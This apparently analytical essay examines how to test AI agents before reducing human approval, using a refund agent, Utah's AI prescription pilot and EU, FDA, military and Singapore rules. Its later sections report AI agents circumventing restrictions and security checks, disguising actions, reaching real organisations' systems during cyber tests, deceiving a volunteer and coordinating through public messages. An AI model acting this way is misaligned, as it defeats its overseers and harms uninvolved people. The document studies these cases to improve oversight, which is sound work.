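Switching increases the number of requests the trial needs. Here the default changes the setting for only 60% of employees, which shrinks the measured effect to 60% of its full size. Detecting it takes about 1 / 0.6², or 2.8, times as many requests as it would if nobody switched.

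### How many sessions rare harm requires

Wrong refunds are common enough to count. A serious event, such as a leak of customer data or a fraud that runs for days, may be so rare that a trial contains none. If serious events occur independently in a fraction *p* of sessions, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with seeing none, at the 95% level, is the one for which

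(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the retailer sees no serious event in 3,000 sessions, it can conclude that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At 20,000 requests a month, that could still mean nearly 20 serious events a month, which would be a very bad outcome.

Comparing two settings is harder still. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

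*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

sessions. For rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, that is about 23,500 per group, or 47,000 in total. This would take all of the retailer's requests for more than two months, and the trial would detect the difference only by letting about 70 serious events happen.

Both calculations assume independent sessions, which is optimistic because sessions share employees, products and the same version of the model. If 30 employees contribute 100 sessions each, and two sessions with the same employee have a correlation of 0.02, the 3,000 sessions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The bound then rises to roughly 1 in 340. A fraudster who strikes twice a year violates the assumption more severely, because a month without an attack contains thousands of sessions but no evidence about fraud.

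Near misses are more frequent than serious harm, so a trial that measures them can be smaller. A near miss is an attempted action that would have caused serious harm if nothing had stopped it. If near misses occur in 2% of sessions under one setting and 1% under the other, about 2,300 sessions per group are enough to detect the difference. The retailer has to count these attempts the same way under both settings, whoever or whatever stops them. Otherwise, an approver that catches and logs more attempts would seem to have made the agent more dangerous.

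But near misses show only how often the agent attempts something harmful. To find out how many attempts get through, the retailer can plant requests of its own, such as a claim on an order that it has already refunded, with the money going to an account it controls. Suppose it finds 50 dangerous attempts in 5,000 ordinary sessions, and the approver allows 30 of 300 planted ones. The estimated rate of harm is

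1% × 10% = 0.1% of sessions,

with a 95% interval of roughly 0.06% to 0.16%. Waiting for real harm in the same 5,000 sessions would produce about five events, and an interval from 0.03% to 0.23%. The extra precision depends on the planted requests being as hard to recognise as real ones. If they are easier, the estimate will be too low however many the retailer plants.

### Conditions for widening and going back

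GitLab, which sells software-development tools, advises customers to set an explicit threshold before giving an agent more autonomy, such as a success rate over a sufficient number of cases. It also warns against reviewers who approve everything. The two pieces of advice conflict when the threshold is the share of the agent's output that people accept, one of the measures GitLab suggests, because acceptance also rises when people stop reading. The retailer would do better to use audited results:

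| Stage | What the agent may do alone | Condition for moving on | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Nothing | The approver misses fewer bad requests than employees do | – |
| Held credit | Grant credit that the retailer can cancel for 24 hours | Employees cancel at least 80% of wrong credits in time | Any leak of customer data |
| Randomised trial | Pay up to $100 where the employee uses automatic refunds | The automatic default adds no more than 2 wrong refunds per 1,000 | A leak, or more than $2,000 lost through one cause |
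| General release | Pay up to $100 for everyone | – | Either of these, or a miss rate above 25% on planted requests |

The numbers are illustrative, but the retailer should set its own before it sees any results. With the 3 extra wrong refunds per 1,000 in the example, the retailer would stay at the randomised trial, and a manager who wanted the release would have to argue openly for changing the limit.

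The retailer also has to decide in advance when it will check the results. Suppose it moves on once 500 refunds in a row contain no serious event. A setting that causes an average of one serious event per 500 refunds has a 37% chance of passing on the first try. If the retailer keeps testing new batches until one passes, the setting has a 90% chance of passing within five batches. The rule should specify the number of attempts as well as the number of refunds. The retailer can be quicker to stop for harm, because a false alarm usually causes some delay, while a false all-clear exposes customers to harm.

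A rollback condition is useful only if people are still available to do the work that the new setting removed. At two minutes each, 20,000 manual approvals take 667 hours a month, the work of about four full-time employees. If the retailer cuts those hours from its staffing budget after the release, it can still switch the setting back, but a growing queue of customers will be waiting for their money.

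### Utah's plan to reduce doctors' review

Utah is testing a staged release of an AI system whose mistakes can affect people's health. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using the system to renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits the system to 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed. The system may not start or change a treatment. If a pharmacy database shows a more recent prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a human professional. Doctronic must report every month how often doctors agreed with the system's approvals and refusals. The state can end the 12-month agreement at any time for any reason.

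The plan has three phases. Doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy. They review renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, according to both Healthesystems and Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In the third phase, they check a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead says the company will sample 10% of cases in the second phase. If 10 of 1,000 renewals were wrong, doctors who reviewed all 1,000 would at least see every error, whereas a 10% sample would have a 35% chance of including none.

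After the move from the first phase to the second, doctors can no longer prevent mistakes by reading renewals before they go out. They can only limit the damage, because by the time they read a renewal a week later, the patient may already have taken the drug.

Doctronic's results for the first five months, as Fierce Healthcare reports them, work out as follows for every 100 requests.

| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
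|---|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal (72) | 66 | 6 |
| The AI passed the case to a doctor (28) | 19 | 9 |

In the 9 cases at the bottom right, the doctor thought the system had been too cautious. The 6 at the top right matter more for the next phase, because those prescriptions would go out before a doctor saw them. The doctors asked for more information in these 6 cases, which does not necessarily mean that renewal would have harmed the patient.

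A second doctor then reviewed those 6 and approved most of them. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raises the agreement rate from 91% to 97%. This procedure could only raise the rate, since nobody rechecked the renewals that the first doctor had approved. The doctors also worked for Doctronic. They judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily overlook a question that the AI had failed to ask. A shadow run in which doctors interviewed the patients themselves, without seeing the AI's recommendation, would be a stronger test.

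The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical licensing board, says reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. Agreement between reviewers is a better benchmark than perfect agreement, although two doctors can both be wrong if they read the same incomplete history. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In cases where its system and the doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought existing limits made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because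 it had scheduled most of the work to measure them for later phases.

The phases are small for detecting rare harm. Even if none of the first 250 patients suffers a serious event, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 84. After 1,250 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 1 in 420. The 191 permitted drugs include psychiatric medication, for which a serious event every few hundred patients would be hard to defend.

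In April, the Utah Medical Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, objecting that the state had not consulted it and that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in reply that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. This answers the concern only for the first phase, which the pilot is meant to move beyond. The state continued the pilot but later removed two drugs from the list, and it set up a joint working group with the board.

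The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Doctors still had to approve every renewal in October, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The pilot has therefore produced evidence about how often doctors agree with the AI, but none about what happens to patients when doctors no longer check renewals first.

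Utah has since approved similar plans for other companies. Nolla Health's app, which prescribes acne creams and gels, started in October. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes its stages: a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after they are issued, and then checks at least 10% each month. If none of those 500 patients had a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 167. Smaller stages are easier to justify for acne treatments because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews, which is an improvement on relying only on the company's own doctors.

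### OpenAI's pause and return to limited use

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI allowed limited, monitored internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company withdrew access after the model did things that the existing tests had not captured.

The first surprise was that the model often kept looking for a way around a technical restriction, where earlier models would stop and return to the user. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on an internal channel, while the public instructions for the task said to publish them. After about an hour, the model got past the restriction and published. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the results and used them in their own work.

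OpenAI's internal use also showed that a series of acceptable steps could lead to an unacceptable result. An approver that judges one action at a time may have no reason to stop any of these steps. On another task, a security check blocked the model. The model then disguised what it was doing to get past the check, and openly described this in its comments to the user. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer.

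Shorter tests were unlikely to reveal these problems. If a model breaks a rule only after an hour of failed attempts, 10,000 ten-minute tests can't detect that behavior. The calculation for rare harm likewise bounds the rate only for sessions like those in the trial.

During the pause, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to follow its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. The user then reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false, which returns the user to the role of approver. OpenAI does not report how often users dismissed a correct alarm.

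To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of its unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity, but it gives no counts. The model also might not repeat the same action in a replay. If it repeated the action only 60% of the time, 40% of the replays would show no misbehavior even without the safeguards, so a fair test would include replays without them.

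One of the low-severity misses was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before doing any damage. The retailer in the refund example should have its stopping rule rate such a near miss by what the command would have done, because the next one may not time out.

OpenAI then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards, but it does not say how many sessions this covers, so outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious circumvention. It had also kept adjusting the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so the replay had tested an earlier version of them.

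### Testing again after a change

Adjustments like these are common during a staged release. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune its system to approve more renewals, because doctors had found it too cautious. That may be sensible, but the agreement rates from the first five months would not apply to the tuned system, because it would approve renewals that the old one passed to a doctor.

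The retailer doesn't have to repeat the whole test after every change. A new model calls for another shadow run and a new set of planted requests. A new tool, such as one that changes delivery addresses, adds harms that weren't on the original list. Temporary staff may check less well than the employees in the trial. The number of requests may triple after Christmas, and auditors who could review a day's refunds by the next morning may fall a week behind.

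Some changes happen without warning, such as when a supplier updates the model. To detect their effects, the retailer could permanently keep a few randomly chosen employees on manual approval. If wrong refunds rise among everyone else but not in this group, the automated setting is more likely to be the cause than a new kind of fraud. Four employees would be too few to reveal a small difference, but they would still maintain the manual skills needed for a rollback.

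### When a realistic test harms outsiders

The more closely a test resembles real use, the more harm an agent can do to people who never agreed to take part. Two disclosures from the summer of 2026 show how this can happen in cybersecurity tests. The agents' task was to break into a simulated system, so they had more reason to attack than a refund agent would.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it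 because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that supplied the test environment.

In the most serious incident, four runs obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. The invented target company had the same name as a real website. In another incident, malware that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two organisations it had been able to reach had not noticed anything.

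The models' false belief also affects how such tests should be interpreted. One model considered that its actions might be real, wrongly decided they were simulated, and carried on. Another recognised that its target was real and continued anyway, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic rightly warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. Still, if an agent behaves differently when it thinks nothing is real, the number of dangerous attempts it makes in an obviously artificial copy may not reliably indicate how many it would make in deployment.

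The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) connected its test to the internet to measure what the models could do under realistic conditions, and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to deceive a volunteer into accepting harmful code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

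The 10 runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used what it left. The share of runs with unauthorised actions is therefore a poor estimate of how often a single agent would take such actions.

AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Anthropic's delay was up to three months, and the difference is a strong argument for monitoring tests as they run. AISI is now introducing dedicated monitoring, tighter network controls and checks that the agent can complete its task in the intended way. Some of AISI's tasks had been misconfigured so that the agent wrongly believed there was no permitted solution. Anthropic lists checking every internet connection beforehand among the measures that could have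 helped, and it thinks clear instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have prevented the access.

The retailer can apply the same precautions while it tests the refund agent on a copy of its systems. It should block connections to the real bank and mail servers at the network level, then test the block by attempting the connections itself. Invented customers need addresses that the retailer controls, because a made-up address may belong to somebody. Someone with the power to stop the runs should watch them and know in advance whom to notify if an action reaches an outsider.

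This isolation ends when the agent starts paying real customers, who then bear part of the risk, including that of being wrongly refused a refund. The law may set further conditions. Zhu and Cai argue that people affected by an agent need their own ways to receive notice, contest decisions and obtain a remedy. Utah's agreement provides some of this by requiring Doctronic to tell patients that they are dealing with an AI and how to complain to the state. The retailer could similarly tell customers when a program has refused a refund and let them ask for an employee. Their complaints would also help the retailer find false blocks that the audits missed.

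## What laws and official test guides require when the human role changes

A company may have to satisfy a regulator before it lets a program make decisions that a person used to make. For each law or official guide, the company needs to know whether a change in autonomy requires a new test, whether people must take part in that test, and whether the test conditions must be realistic. Most of these texts cover the first question in much more detail than the other two.

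The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to certain uses. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to a medical device in advance, and the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons. Singapore has published a voluntary framework for AI agents. It also hosted the meeting that led to the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). The Consensus sets out research priorities and good practice, and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

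| Text | Legal force | Does more autonomy trigger a new test? | Must people take part? | Must conditions be realistic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably, unless the provider planned for the change | Not expressly | No, but the Act allows real-world tests |
| FDA change plans | The statute is binding, the guidance is not | Usually a new application, if the intended use changes | Depends on the device | Depends on the device |
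| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the department, for weapons | Yes, like other later changes | Yes, in operational tests | Yes |
| Singapore Consensus, principle on human oversight | None | No, approval can relax as the agent proves reliable | Not stated | Not stated |

### The EU's rules on human oversight

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices. It also treats a system as high-risk if its provider, the company that puts it on the market, intends it for one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Most coding agents and the refund agent in the earlier example fall into neither group, so the high-risk rules would not require a new assessment if a company removed their permission prompts.

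These rules do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

This gives companies a reason to remove human checks early. A provider that starts selling a recruitment system without a human check in November 2027 can keep selling it without a new assessment, as long as the design stays the same. If it removes the check in January 2028 instead, the change may bring the system under the rules.

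Article 14 of the Act will require that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. These requirements largely overlap with Passi and Singh's four conditions: knowledge, observation, control and intervention.

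But Article 14 does not specify how to test any of these abilities. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, but largely leaves the choice of metric to them. A provider of recruitment software could plant bad recommendations and count how many the recruiters catch. It could instead measure only the model's accuracy and present the override button as evidence of human oversight.

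The Act also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A related duty, which already applies to AI systems generally, became weaker in July. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Under the European Union's amended text, they must support the development of that literacy but need not guarantee any specific level.

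### Would removing an approval step count as a substantial modification?

Before putting a high-risk system on the market, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. A substantial modification makes it a new system that needs a new assessment. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank, a modification is substantial if it comes after the system's release and the first assessment did not foresee or plan it. It must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or change the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

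Suppose a company buys a system that ranks job applicants, and its recruiters approve every rejection. The company now wants the system to reject the lower-ranked half without anyone's approval.

The system is high-risk before and after this change. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, so keeping a recruiter in the process would not exempt the company. But a provider may have classified a tool as not high-risk if it only prepares an assessment, for example by putting CVs into a standard format. Letting that tool reject applicants would give it a new, high-risk purpose.

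The next step is to check the provider's original assessment. If the provider described automatic rejection, assessed its risks and set limits on it, switching on automatic rejection within those limits is not a substantial modification. If the provider assessed the system only with recruiters approving every rejection, the company has to consider whether the change affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

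Human oversight is one of the requirements, and the approval step was probably the main way of meeting it. According to CERRE, changes that may affect compliance include both new human-oversight arrangements and functions that let a system operate more autonomously. *Recital 128* of the Act, which helps to interpret the binding articles, refers to any change that "may affect" compliance. On that reading, the company can't assume it still complies just because recruiters will receive a daily list of rejections and can reverse any of them.

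The Commission's older guide to product law, which CERRE uses for comparison, supports the same conclusion. It treats a change as substantial if the original risk assessment did not foresee it and it creates a new kind of hazard or raises the level of risk. Removing recruiters' approval of each case could raise the risk. A recruiter might notice after a few rejections that the system was marking down everyone with a foreign degree, but without that check it could reject hundreds of people before anyone looked.

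Changing the human role may also change the system's intended purpose, because the Act's definition of that term includes the conditions of use the provider specifies. If the instructions require a recruiter to approve each rejection, a company that drops this step is no longer using the system for the purpose the provider assessed.

So an unplanned removal of the approval step would probably be a substantial modification, but no authority has settled the point. In June, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this, according to CERRE. Guidelines would not settle it conclusively either. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. CERRE's analysis drew on input from members including Apple, Booking.com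 and Microsoft, which have an interest in a narrow definition of substantial modification, though its author takes sole responsibility for it.

If the company made the change itself, it would become the provider of the modified system and would have to do the new assessment. Under the July amendments, the original vendor would have to supply technical documentation, disclose known failures and allow access for testing. The law is less clear if the company only changes an option in the vendor's own menu. CERRE discusses a similar case, in which an HR department lowers its shortlist cut-off through the vendor's configuration interface. This may change the risks even though nobody has touched the code. Autonomy settings are usually options of this kind, so a vendor could spare its customers much uncertainty by assessing every setting it offers.

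Even a new assessment need not include an experiment with recruiters. The Act lets providers of recruitment systems do the assessment themselves, without an outside body. Under the product-law guide, they also need not repeat tests of anything the change does not affect. A careful provider would conclude that the change affects recruiters' behaviour and test it, but a less careful one could rewrite only the risk analysis and the instructions.

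The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a program makes alone and that significantly affect them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The company might not comply with this rule if a recruiter approves rejections without reading them.

### General-purpose agents have no baseline

Whether a change counts as a substantial modification is judged against an earlier assessment of the system, which a general-purpose assistant usually lacks. CERRE gives the example of a company that provides an assistant to all employees, including HR staff who use it to summarise CVs but still rank applicants themselves. It is unclear whether this use gives the assistant a high-risk purpose.

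The example becomes harder if the provider adds planning and access to the company's systems, because the agent may then start doing high-risk work that nobody specifically assigned to it. An employee might ask it to "get the applications ready for Monday", and it might discard the weakest 50. The rule on changed purposes assumes that a person or company decided to use the system in a new way, and CERRE considers it poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the agent's own behaviour. Relaxing such an agent's autonomy setting may therefore create the risks that the Act is meant to control without clearly triggering a new assessment.

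### Real-world tests under Article 60

As amended, Article 60 of the AI Act allows, but does not require, providers to test high-risk systems on real cases under certain conditions. They may do so only before they place the system on the market or put it into service. In July, the European Union extended this option from Annex III systems to many products under Annex I.

If the change is a substantial modification, Article 60 seems to fit a trial of automatic rejection on half of the company's vacancies, because the result is a new system that is not yet on the market. If it isn't, the company would be testing a system already in use, which Article 60 does not cover. Developers often compare versions by sending a random share of users to the new one. CERRE describes this practice and finds the Act unclear about when it counts as ordinary development and when as real-world testing.

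The conditions in Article 60 protect the people in a test, but they also limit what the test can measure. Participants generally have to give informed consent, so the results may not apply to applicants who would refuse. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A trial of automatic rejection would therefore have more human supervision than the setting it is meant to represent. These safeguards are sensible, but a good result shows only that the system works with them in place.

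A test may last six months and be extended once for another six. A company with 3,000 applications a month could collect at most 36,000 in that time. That is fewer than the roughly 47,000 needed to compare rates of serious harm in the refund example, so the company would also need data from near misses and planted cases.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again. The FDA recommends, in guidance finalised in December 2024, that a plan contain a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, a plan might let the maker of tumour-detection software retrain it on images from a new scanner, provided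 the software still detects a stated share of tumours in a fixed test.

Under the guidance, planned changes should keep the device within its intended use, so a plan is a poor way to remove a clinician. A program that helps a radiologist who reads every scan has a different use from one that clears normal scans without anyone reading them. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA gave the change from aiding a diagnosis to making a definitive one as an example of a change in intended use. A maker that wants to make this change should therefore expect to file a new application, with evidence about the device working alone. In Utah's prescription pilot, by contrast, the agreement sets out the reduction in doctors' review before the earlier phases have produced evidence.

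The AI Act's exemption for planned changes may be wider. A provider chooses what its first assessment covers, so it could include both a supervised and an unsupervised version from the start. That would be reasonable if the provider tested both with users. If it tested only the supervised version and described the other as a future option, the assessment would include the planned change but no evidence about it.

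Planned changes can also have effects outside the device, which a plan that tests only the updated program will miss. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily an alarm sounds on the ward. An update to the first program may follow its change plan exactly and still make the second, unaltered program less reliable. If the updated program classifies more patients as low-risk, nurses will also hear fewer alarms and may check those patients less often.

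### What military testers measure about operators

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the text in ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies. The US Defense Department's own rules come closer than the civilian ones to requiring situated tests.

Directive 3000.09 requires the department to test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in realistic conditions before using them. If a weapon changes after its initial operational test, testers must check that its critical safety features have not deteriorated. They must also identify any new operating states, such as a mode in which the weapon selects targets without an operator, and test these further as necessary. Removing an approval step from a weapon would create such a state. The directive also requires weapons to allow commanders and operators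 to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it does not set a minimum rate at which operators must catch errors.

US law defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether typical military users can use the equipment effectively. People therefore have to take part, and a test with only the engineers who built the system would not qualify. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

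The Department of Defense has also published guidebooks that advise testers during development. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls testing in several areas critical, including three that concern operators: human-systems integration (how well the equipment suits the people who use it), human-machine teaming (how well the people and the equipment work together), and calibrated trust (whether operators rely on the system as much as its performance justifies).

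Measuring calibrated trust requires some wrong advice. Suppose operators receive 200 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Operator accepted | Operator rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 180 correct recommendations | 171 | 9 |
| 20 wrong recommendations | 18 | 2 |

The operators accept 95% of the system's correct recommendations and 90% of its wrong ones, so they can hardly tell them apart. Their overall acceptance rate of 94.5% might still look like well-placed confidence, because the system is right 90% of the time. They make the right decision in 173 cases, compared with 180 if they had accepted every recommendation. A tester would not learn any of this by asking them how much they trust the system. To find out what a new autonomy setting does, testers could compare the acceptance rates for correct and wrong recommendations before and after the change.

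The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) directly addresses removing operators or greatly reducing their involvement. It recommends repeated evaluation as capabilities grow, because one test before release can't cover a system that keeps gaining independence. Civilian companies could use this approach without adopting the department's rules, although few can require their typical users to attend a field test.

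### Singapore and autonomy based on an agent's record

Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents asks organisations to decide which actions need human approval. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, there are four kinds of trigger. For the refund agent, they might work as follows:

- High-stakes decisions: a refund above $100.
- Irreversible actions: a payment that the bank cannot recall.
- Outlier behaviour: 30 refunds in an hour for messages with almost the same wording.
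- Limits that the user sets: an employee asks to see every claim about kettles.

The third trigger would catch some frauds in which each refund looks harmless on its own. But like Article 14, these triggers determine when to involve a person without specifying how to test whether that person makes good decisions.

The Singapore Consensus advises developers to use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, so that agents earn more autonomy instead of getting it by default. Oversight can then take other forms, such as monitoring, reviewing actions in batches or having another AI system assist. Bengio and colleagues describe the document as a scientific consensus, not policy, so nobody has to follow it.

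This approach is sensible because it starts with more supervision and calls for evidence before reducing it, whereas a company in a hurry might begin with the loosest setting. It also allows for the fact that people can't approve every step of a long task. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. They also cite work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

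But an agent's record under supervision also reflects the supervisors' work. Suppose an agent attempts 20 harmful actions in 1,000 tasks and people stop 18 of them. The results include only two harmful actions, a rate of 0.2%, but without human approval the same agent would carry out all 20. The record therefore has to count every action the agent attempted, including those that people refused.

Even a correct count of attempts does not show whether people can still step in. The older automation research suggests that stepping in may get harder as the machine improves. The next table compares two hypothetical periods.

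| | With approval | After relaxing approval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a dangerous attempt | 2% | 0.5% |
| Share that people stop or undo in time | 80% | 10% |
| Tasks that end in harm | 0.4% | 0.45% |

The agent has become four times as reliable, yet slightly more tasks end in harm. If its failure rate were 0.4% instead of 0.5%, relaxing approval would have reduced the share of tasks that end in harm to 0.36%. So despite the objection, an agent's record is still relevant, because a good enough record can compensate for weaker human control. But nobody can tell how good the record has to be without measuring that control.

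The Consensus partly anticipates this. Its other principles include making agents easy to interrupt and understand, and it advises matching human involvement to how risky and reversible each action is. It also prioritizes research on how oversight shifts during real use. Yet its advice on when to relax approval refers only to the agent's performance. A stronger rule would require two records, one of what the agent attempts and one of how often people catch planted failures under the looser setting. If people caught planted failures less often, the company would restore the approval step even if the agent had done nothing wrong.
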